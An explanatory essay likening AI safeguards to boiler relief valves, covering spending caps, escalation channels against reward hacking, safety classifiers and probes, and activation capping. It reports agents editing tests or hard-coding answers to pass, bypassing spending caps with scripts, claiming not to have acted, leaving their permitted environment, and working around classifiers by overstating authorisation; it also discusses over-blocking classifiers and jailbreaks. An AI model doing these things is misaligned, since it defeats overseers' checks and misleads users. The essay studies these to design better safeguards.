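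The order of events is uncertain. By the line numbers the user cites, the notice about the subscription limit came at the very end of the session's transcript, after the scripts. The session may therefore have started using the paid route before its allowance ran out, in which case the limit did not prompt the switch. The user also concluded that the $600 figure had worked as a notification. A monthly amount works that way when OpenAI's enforcement switch is off, but it is unclear from the post whether that was the reason.

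Neither uncertainty changes the main lesson that a cap limits only the usage it counts. The subscription limit counted and stopped only subscription use. The scripts ran as separate programs, so their requests did not appear in Codex's own log, and the user discovered them on the billing page. Unlike a boiler, which cannot fit itself with a second outlet, a coding agent can write new programs, and any key it can read may let those programs make requests that the cap does not count. The practical defences are to keep such keys out of the agent's reach and to set a hard limit on each key instead of relying on the agent's own count.

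An agent stopped by a limit may also look for another way to continue. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) reports two tests in which agents met ordinary error messages. In one, a web page did not exist, and agents without any defence responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses that the user had not asked for. In the other, a service rejected requests because there had been too many, returning error 429, as OpenAI's hard limit does. Agents without any defence responded unsafely in 11.1% of those runs. A refusal message should therefore state what the agent may do next, such as save its work and stop.

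### What happens after the trip

An agent's total spending never falls, so a spending cap has nothing like a valve's blowdown. Work can resume only after someone or something resets the count to zero or raises the cap.

OpenAI's hard limit resets at the start of the next monthly cycle unless the customer raises or removes it sooner. The reset does not depend on whether the fault has been fixed, so a retry loop that the cap stops on 31 July can start again on 1 August. If a runaway agent reaches the limit on the 3rd, a whole company can be without service for four weeks.

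Requiring human approval before an agent resumes gives people a chance to find out why it stopped. TokenOps blocks every further call on a halted run until an operator resumes it, and an Anthropic session stays paused until the customer raises or removes the cap. But the work has to wait, and people can start approving out of habit. One participant in the Codex discussion suggested that each approval cover a fixed sum for one task, since people soon click through a repeated warning without reading it.

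RATION, which Du and colleagues designed mainly against prompt injection, resumes by itself. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Some of RATION's limits come from the user's request, such as a maximum of $200 per transfer or three emails in total, and the program blocks any action that would break these hard limits. For each kind of task, it also sets softer limits on total tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens used. It sets each of these at the level that 95% of harmless past runs of similar tasks stayed below. When an agent is about to cross a softer limit, the program holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider, and then multiplies that limit by 1.5.

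With a first threshold of 17,000 tokens, the next ones are 25,500, 38,250 and about 57,400. In general, after n interventions the threshold is

T × 1.5ⁿ

where T is the starting value. This is the reverse of blowdown, since RATION lets the reading climb further before it acts again. Both rules prevent chatter, since an agent just over its threshold would otherwise face an interruption at every step. But a valve pays for the gap in lost steam, and RATION pays for it in protection. An agent that repeats its request each time can reach ten times the original threshold after only six interruptions. The soft thresholds therefore limit how long an agent can go without a challenge, and only the hard limits cap anything.

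Du and colleagues tested the whole system on four collections of attacks. The attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest collection and to 1.4% or less on the other three. Most of the protection came from the hard limits. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, limits drawn from the user's request cut the success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%, and a list of permitted tools cut it to 5.9%. Adding the rising thresholds lowered it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks agents completed without an attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. On the telecoms tasks from the hardest collection, the rising thresholds stopped no further attacks, although agents completed slightly more of their work.

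## Giving a model a permitted way to give up

Steam leaves a boiler through the relief valve because an open valve resists it less than the steel wall. If AI models behave similarly, a model that cannot finish its task honestly should cheat less when it has an easy, permitted way to stop. Most tests of this idea use programming tasks, where cheating is fairly easy to recognise.

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox et al., 2026) defines it as achieving a high reward on a proxy objective without achieving what the designers intended. For a coding agent, the proxy is usually a set of tests that run its code and compare the results with the expected answers. The agent can pass by fixing the code or by rewriting the failing test. Meek and colleagues reduced reward hacking by capping activations,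 the numbers a model computes internally. Giving the model a permitted way to give up doesn't require access to those numbers.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

An honest pass is often hard to tell from a dishonest one. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making an honest pass impossible. They took 349 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong. If the specification implies f(2) = 4, the test requires 5. In the other version, the wrong test appears alongside the correct one, so f(2) must equal both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the known correct fix failed the altered tests.

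The agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test. Passing therefore meant breaking the instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. On SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected one wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, at 2.9% for GPT-5 when the tests expected one wrong answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as code that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

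In this set-up, an agent that noticed the flaw could not easily act on the instruction to stop. After each failed submission the program reported which tests had failed, and the agent could submit up to ten times. Zhong and colleagues then added an exit. An agent that found an error in the task could end the run at once by submitting a short phrase that flagged the error for a human. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Success on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly, so the models rarely used the exit to avoid work they could do.

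The exit also let the agent avoid further failed attempts, but that probably explains little of the effect. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models only from 33% to 38%, whereas the exit lowered GPT-5's rate by 45 percentage points.

The wording of the instructions also affected cheating, though less on the realistic tasks. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain the flaw. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Telling GPT-5 to stop therefore reduced cheating on those tasks much less than giving it a way to stop did.

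If a model ignores the permitted way to give up, a developer can make cheating harder instead. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in every model Zhong and colleagues tried it on, but it also made the models' honest work worse.

### A channel for reporting broken tests

The tests in ImpossibleBench are deliberately contradictory, and the models date from 2025. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave newer models nine contest problems whose tests were broken by accident. Each had a known defect, such as a checker that accepted only one of several valid answers. Unlike ImpossibleBench tasks, these problems have correct solutions, but the checker may reject them.

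Gomez varied whether the agent had an escalation channel, which was a tool for sending a written report to a human reviewer, and whether it had a policy document that listed forbidden shortcuts. Eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot each attempted every problem five times under each arrangement, for 45 runs per model. A run counted as cheating if the agent hard-coded an answer or edited the test files. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent filed a report when it had both the channel and the policy.

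| Model | Cheating with neither | Channel only | Policy only | Both | Reports filed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.4% | 28.9% | 31.1% | 17.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.2% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 17.8% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
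| Grok 4.5 | 37.8% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8.9% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| All eight | 23.6% | 15.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The channel alone cut cheating by about a third, less than the policy alone did. Two models cheated more often with the channel, by one and two runs out of 45, which could easily be chance. Four models stopped cheating under the policy alone, so their zeros in the "both" column can't be attributed to the channel. Adding the channel to the policy helped most clearly with GPT-5.3 Codex and Grok 4.5, where it eliminated the last three and four cheating runs, respectively.

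Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an easier exit. With the policy alone, the prompt told the agent not to complete the task if that would break the policy. With both, it told the agent that it had to escalate and that escalating did not count as failure, and some of the improvement may come from that reassurance. A little may also come from how the models were selected. Gomez chose nearly all of them because they had cheated in at least 8% of runs, and used those same runs as the baseline, so a model near that threshold, such as Kimi, could have improved by luck.

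The definition of cheating is also strict. Of the 95 runs in the table in which an agent edited the test files, 70 ended with a correct solution, so the agent had often repaired a broken test. It still did so without permission, and agents disclosed the edit in the submitted answer in only three of the 95 runs.

Of the 154 reports agents filed, 153 named the real defect, and only two came from runs that also involved cheating. The agents did not use the channel to avoid work either, since they solved 52.5% of problems with both measures in place and 50.6% with neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which filed the most reports, filed one in 24 runs with both measures in place and also submitted a correct solution in 10 of them. It could do both because a report did not end the run, whereas the flag in ImpossibleBench did.

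However, Gomez never offered the channel on problems whose tests were sound, so the study cannot show how often agents would raise false alarms. Even accurate reports take up reviewers' time, and with both measures in place, the agents filed a report in about a quarter of runs. If each report took ten minutes to check, 1,000 runs would create about 44 hours of work.

Gomez had found a larger effect in an earlier study, which tested ten models in a scenario where they could resort to blackmail. Giving the models a way to report the problem lowered the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. Results with several agents are less encouraging. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

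### When models do not take the exit

A relief valve opens by itself, but an AI model has to recognise that it should stop and then choose to use its exit. Gemini 3.5 Flash never filed a report when it had both the channel and the policy, and Ramp's agents likewise never used their tool for requesting more budget.

The model often recognises the problem but does not report it. Across all 1,800 of Gomez's runs, including some with only a one-line instruction against cheating, the agent raised a concern about the tests in its reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs. It raised one in its submitted answer in only 11.8%, although every agent could have added a comment to its answer. The one-line instruction doubled Gemini 3.5 Flash's cheating rate from 24.4% to 48.9%. The instruction told the model to leave the task unfinished if it met a conflict, but provided no way to report one.

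Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, measured the same weakness outside coding. They built 263 pairs of office-style tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two records that disagree, which means the agent should refuse or ask a question instead of proceeding. An agent that always refuses or always proceeds cannot pass both tasks in a pair.

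On average, the 17 models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 91.7% and 43.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should have declined, at 79.0% compared with 76.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on complete pairs, 59.5%.

When the reason to stop emerged partway through a task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. The models were about as likely to refuse or ask when a faulty task called for an action that would change something (63.0%) as when it called only for a report (62.0%). In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the faulty tasks, the agent acted and then claimed that it had not, which is worse than having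 no way to give up because the user has no reason to check.

### How much an exit should pay

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, many of them working on tasks that were impossible by accident, left their permitted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names difficult tasks without a safe exit as one of the causes. In response, the company is making more use of training rewards for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has to decide how large these rewards should be.

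Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 and failing them earns 0. Cheating always passes, but the developer catches it with probability q and then deducts 1 instead of paying 1. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

At q = 0.2, cheating has an expected reward of 0.6, so the reward for giving up must exceed 0.6 to make it the better choice on an impossible task. But the expected reward of an honest attempt equals its chance of success, so a reward slightly above 0.6 also makes giving up the better choice on every solvable task where that chance is below 60%. Such a reward is like a relief valve that leaks steam below its set pressure. At q = 0.5, cheating has an expected reward of zero. A reward of 0.01 for giving up is then enough, and the model gives up only on tasks with less than a 1% chance of success.

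Giving up on some of these tasks is better than the alternative, because the model would otherwise have cheated. At q = 0.2, a model that maximized only its expected score would have cheated on the tasks with less than a 60% chance of success. The loss is limited to tasks that the model would have attempted honestly, because it found no way to cheat or did not tend to.

A developer can prevent most unjustified exits by rewarding only justified ones. Suppose a model that exits gets a reward of 0.7 if a reviewer confirms that the task is broken, and nothing otherwise. A model that is 90% sure the task is broken can expect 0.63 from exiting, slightly more than from cheating. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance, it can expect 0.07, and an honest attempt is usually better. But on a sound task where an honest attempt has a 30% chance of success, cheating still has the highest expected reward,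 at 0.6. Changing that requires better detection of cheating or a heavier penalty for it.

The penalty should fall on cheating and not on honest mistakes. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on grade-school maths by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn more reward more likely in future. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays better than the exit when

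λ < p ÷ (1 − p)

Giving up earned no reward in any of these runs, but a harsh enough penalty for mistakes still made the model do it too often. Before this training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.3. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, the trained model answered at most 3% of the problems, although it could originally solve most of them. In the one run with a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above break-even, it kept answering.

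Checking the exit does not fully prevent overuse either. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained two small coding models to judge whether programs were correct. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward without being checked. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, so false alarms earned nothing. They set this second reward so that, at the model's initial success rate, reporting a bug would earn on average either two or three times the fixed reward. When it was two times, both models recognised correct programs about as often after training as before. When it was three times, the share of correct programs they recognised fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

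Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to spillover, in which each reward for catching a real bug makes the model more inclined to answer "buggy" even about sound programs. When they trained one of the models on buggy programs alone, it was calling every correct program buggy within 30 steps. These are single runs of small models, but they suggest that a developer who rewards a model for flagging broken tasks should include plenty of sound ones and track how often the model wrongly flags them.

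## Classifiers that stop a model's answer

A model given a safe way to stop may not use it, but a classifier can stop an answer without the model's cooperation. The classifier scores the conversation while the model writes, and the surrounding program cuts the answer off when the score passes a set point. AI companies use such classifiers mainly against misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

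Some products rely heavily on these classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

The classifier may be a second language model or a probe. A probe is a small formula applied to the first model's activations, the internal numbers that model already computes to produce its answer. A probe therefore adds very little computation and, unlike capping, does not change the activations.

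### From token scores to a stop

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic built for its Claude models. At each token, the probe multiplies the model's internal numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score z. A standard formula turns the score into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

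A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −4 means about 2%.

A single token can score high in a harmless sentence, so the program smooths the scores before comparing them with the set point. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the last 16 tokens. Suppose harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones +4. One +4 among fifteen harmless tokens gives an average of −3.5, which is too low to stop the answer. If the text turns harmful, the average passes 0 at the ninth harmful token and 2 at the thirteenth. Smoothing prevents false trips but allows some overshoot, and a higher set point allows more. In service, the program uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

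Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to tokens that the probe already scored as harmful, so the opening had little effect on training. The same weighting heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation, where a single alarm would end the answer.

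How a probe combines its token scores matters most for long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that screen for cyberattacks by reading the user's prompt to Google's Gemini models, but not the answer. Some test prompts buried a harmful request in a huge amount of computer code. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks because the harmless code diluted the signal. One that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none, but it wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. A third, which used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. The probes also differed in other ways, but these results fit what one would expect from the different ways of combining scores.

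### A cheap screen and an expensive check

Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a second model of similar capability could double the cost of the service. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on a similar monitoring task while using about a millionth of the computing. Developers therefore increasingly use a probe to screen all traffic and a language model to check what the probe flags.

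Anthropic's first version, in 2025, had no probe. It used one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The company trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude could discuss. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But it added 23.7% to computing costs, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

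In the 2026 version, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the cases it received. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

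Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious breaches per 100,000 test attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
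| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The savings are the clearest result. The last design's lower breach rate could easily be luck, because it had one breach in about 198,000 attempts, when the third design's rate would have predicted 1.7. Most of the drop in refusals did not come from adding the probe. Anthropic reports that refusals have fallen by 87% since the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but its later rebuild of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

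Google's system uses two set points. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and has a language model judge the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error margins were wide. Even at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, the combination did slightly better than Flash. Google has since deployed probes of this kind. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first detects sensitive topics such as biology rather than suspected jailbreaks.

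### Choosing the set point

Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest. It makes 95 correct stops and about 1,000 false ones, so about 91% of its stops are false. This happens even though the classifier is accurate, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1.

A developer can move the set point or improve the classifier. The table compares these options, using invented rates for the higher and lower set points.

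| Change | Harmful exchanges caught | False stops | Share of stops that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (95% caught, 0.1% wrongly stopped) | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Lower set point (98%, 0.5%) | 98 | 5,000 | 98% |
| Higher set point (80%, 0.02%) | 80 | 200 | 71% |
| Better classifier (95%, 0.01%) | 95 | 100 | 51% |

Lowering the set point catches three more harmful exchanges and causes 4,000 more false stops, or about 1,333 for each additional catch. The original set point averaged only about 11 false stops per catch, so the average is a poor guide to whether a developer should lower the set point. More than a thousand false stops may be acceptable to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent an offensive joke.

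Kramár and colleagues chose their set point by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates:

50 × false-stop rate + 5 × miss rate

In the example, this gives 0.30 for the original set point, 0.35 for the lower one and 1.01 for the higher one, so the original is best. The formula weights the false-stop rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but harmful exchanges are much rarer than harmless ones. One miss among 100 harmful exchanges raises the miss rate by one percentage point, while one false stop among a million harmless ones raises the false-stop rate by 0.0001 points. With these numbers, the formula counts one miss as much as about 1,000 false stops.

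The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 8.6% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. At those rates, the million exchanges above would produce 91 correct flags and about 7,000 false ones. That many false flags is acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, but not if it ends the answer.

False stops also affect some users more than others. The same probe flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, almost ten times its rate for ordinary coding prompts. A low average rate can therefore hide frequent false stops for one profession. Long tasks are also more likely to be stopped by mistake. If an agent makes 500 calls and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false stop, 39% of its harmless runs will hit at least one. At 0.01% per call, about 5% will.

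### A deliberately low set point

Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked requests that were very likely harmless as a safety margin. This resembles setting a relief valve well below the pressure at which the vessel would fail. But biologists had no operating margin, because their normal work was already above the set point.

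In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related stops by about 85% in its tests. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The aim was to separate harmless from dangerous requests more accurately, which corresponds to the last row of the table, not the third. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from weaker detection of dangerous requests.

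Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's cybersecurity classifiers reached the top of the company's test of harmful requests. They also interrupted less harmless work than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Detection rates like this depend on the test set. For example, Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence of how well it would block an unknown one.

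Benchmark scores give some idea of how much the safeguards hinder honest users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than the otherwise identical Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of its cyber safeguards. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. If the testers counted every blocked question as wrong, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions.

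### Text that has already appeared

Most chat services show an answer as the model writes it, so if the classifier trips at the thirteenth harmful token, the user may already have read the first twelve. Those twelve tokens hardly matter in a long laboratory procedure, but they may matter a great deal if the dangerous part is a single number or a password. A developer can hold back the latest tokens until the classifier has scored them. At 50 tokens per second, a 16-token buffer delays the text by about a third of a second. Holding back the whole answer removes the problem, but the user has to wait until the answer is finished.

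Tests can hide this overshoot. In one comparison of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues judged the harmfulness of the complete answer but counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even near the end of a harmful answer. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes what happens when a classifier interrupts Fable 5 and the software developer has set up a weaker model to take over. If the classifier trips before any text appears, the second model writes the whole answer. If it trips partway through, the program keeps the partial text on the screen, marks the break and has the second model continue from what Fable 5 has already written. However, developers have to drop any half-written commands to tools, because no program can read an incomplete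 command.

### Switching to a weaker model

Switching to a less capable model still gives an honest user an answer, though a somewhat worse one, when a refusal would give them nothing. This makes false stops less harmful, so a developer can use a lower set point. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, but switching clearly preserved most of the value.

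The relief route is safe only if it leads to a less dangerous model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers tripped consistently in its tests of cyber skills, so the model performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 there. The safeguard therefore has to detect the subject reliably and hand over to a model whose abilities the company already accepts, but it doesn't have to make the stronger model harmless.

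Anthropic's apps switch models automatically by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Blocked biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and cyber requests to Opus 4.8. The second model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Developers who connect their own software to Claude must set up the switch themselves and include it in every request, or the user gets a refusal.

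The route to the second model can back up like a shared discharge pipe. If that model is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance, the request ends in a refusal, according to Bricken and colleagues, so the limit still works but the user gets no answer.

Anthropic initially planned a hidden limit on help with developing advanced language models. According to the June system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would be less effective at this work, with no switch to another model and no notice to the user. Anthropic's help page now lists the subject among those that cause a visible switch. A hidden limit gives attackers less to learn from, but honest users cannot tell a weakened answer from the model's best.

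Companies can also have people review cases. Anthropic's system card lists "offline monitoring and investigation" among its safeguards, alongside real-time probes. This review can find patterns across many conversations, but it comes too late to stop an answer. It also wastes reviewers' time when most alarms are false. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,095 stops in the example would take about 91 hours, 83 of them spent on harmless exchanges.

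### How long a stop lasts

After an automatic switch in Anthropic's apps, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation instead. When several agents work together, only the agent that tripped the classifier moves from Fable to the weaker model.

Sending the same request to Fable again usually fails because the text that tripped the classifier is still in the conversation. In this way the classifier is like a relief valve that stays open while the pressure is high. The user can often clear the stop by editing the earlier message, but clearing it shows only that the wording has changed.

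Stopping a whole conversation makes it harder for a persistent user to keep trying than stopping a single answer does, but a false alarm does more damage, because one early in a long task can degrade everything after it. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to stopping the whole conversation, though it is easy to reset manually. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that come before any text appears, including those in biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, so an honest user may pay for a false stop.

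### What the score measures

A classifier's score estimates how closely a conversation resembles examples that the developer labelled as forbidden. It doesn't measure harm, which also depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A chemist doing similar work today might ask the same questions as a poisoner, and no classifier could distinguish them by the text alone.

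Developers partly deal with this by restricting categories of request in which misuse is more common. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often work from. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. It also runs a programme that verifies biologists and security specialists using information from outside the conversation, so it can give them looser limits without relying on a better score from the classifier.

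The classifier checks files, search results and saved memories as well as the user's messages, so a web page can trigger it even if the user typed nothing suspicious. People can also word harmful requests to keep the classifier's score low. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Unlike steam in a boiler, though, a model that works around a classifier is reacting to the limit.

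## Capping activations inside a model

Activation capping lets a developer with access to a model's activations change them while the model works, using a rule much like a relief valve's. A program measures one quantity inside the model and, whenever it passes a set point, removes the excess. This changes the course of the answer without stopping it, whereas a classifier that stops an answer leaves the activations unchanged.

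### Activations, directions and projections

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. The token enters as a list of several thousand numbers, each layer adds changes to the list, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The list at any stage is an activation vector, h. Just as two numbers mark a point on a map, h marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

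Researchers who study these vectors generally hold that particular directions in the space correspond to particular features of the text. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of a direction for the basketball player Michael Jordan. The further h extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present at that token. To measure how far it extends, one drops a perpendicular from the point onto a line in that direction. The distance from the origin to the foot of the perpendicular is the projection, p. If v is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, then

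p = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

For example, with only two dimensions, h = (5, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8) give p = 3 + 4 = 7.

The cap uses p as its reading and compares it with a set point, τ:

h becomes h − max(0, p − τ)v

The projection is 7, which is 2 above the cap of τ = 5. The program subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (3.8, 3.4), with a projection of 5. If the projection had been 4, the program would have subtracted nothing. The cap moves the point only along v, so whatever the model represents at right angles to v stays the same at that layer.

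### Proportional action without a blowdown

The cap removes 0.1 from a reading of 5.1 and 2 from a reading of 7, so it resembles a relief valve that opens in proportion to the excess pressure rather than one that pops fully open. It is more exact than a valve because the program removes the whole excess before the next layer runs, which prevents any overshoot at the layer where it acts.

The cap has no blowdown either, because it trips and resets at the same value and applies to each token separately. Suppose the readings for four successive tokens are 4.9, 5.1, 4.8 and 5.2. The program leaves the first and third alone, and subtracts 0.1 from the second and 0.2 from the fourth. If the pressure crossed a pop valve's set point this often, the valve would chatter and wreck its seat. A cap doesn't need a gap between its trip and reset values, because it makes only a tiny change when the reading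 is just over the limit.

However, the effects of a cap last beyond the token. At every layer, the model stores information about the tokens it has processed and uses it to process later ones. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to the 100 tokens before it. When the program changes an activation, it changes some of what the model passes along these links.

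The program deletes the excess instead of sending it through a relief route. The model goes on writing and the user receives no notice, so it is easy to lose track of how often the limit acts. A gauge that measured the projection just after the cap would never show more than 5, however high the projection had been before. For the reading to be useful, a developer has to record it before the cap changes it.

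### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) introduced activation capping to deal with "persona drift". A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character from a huge body of text. Its developer then trains it to answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. Persona drift occurs when the model slips out of this role in some conversations and behaves in strange or harmful ways.

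Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that would measure how far a model had slipped. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. They put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and used a second model to pick out the answers that really were in character. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers, and did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

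axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation in the other roles

They calculated it at every layer of three models anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A high projection means the model is behaving like its usual Assistant, and a low one means it is playing another role. As a check, they also searched statistically for the main way the roles differ. In all three models this produced a similar direction, with evaluators and consultants near one end and bards and ghosts near the other.

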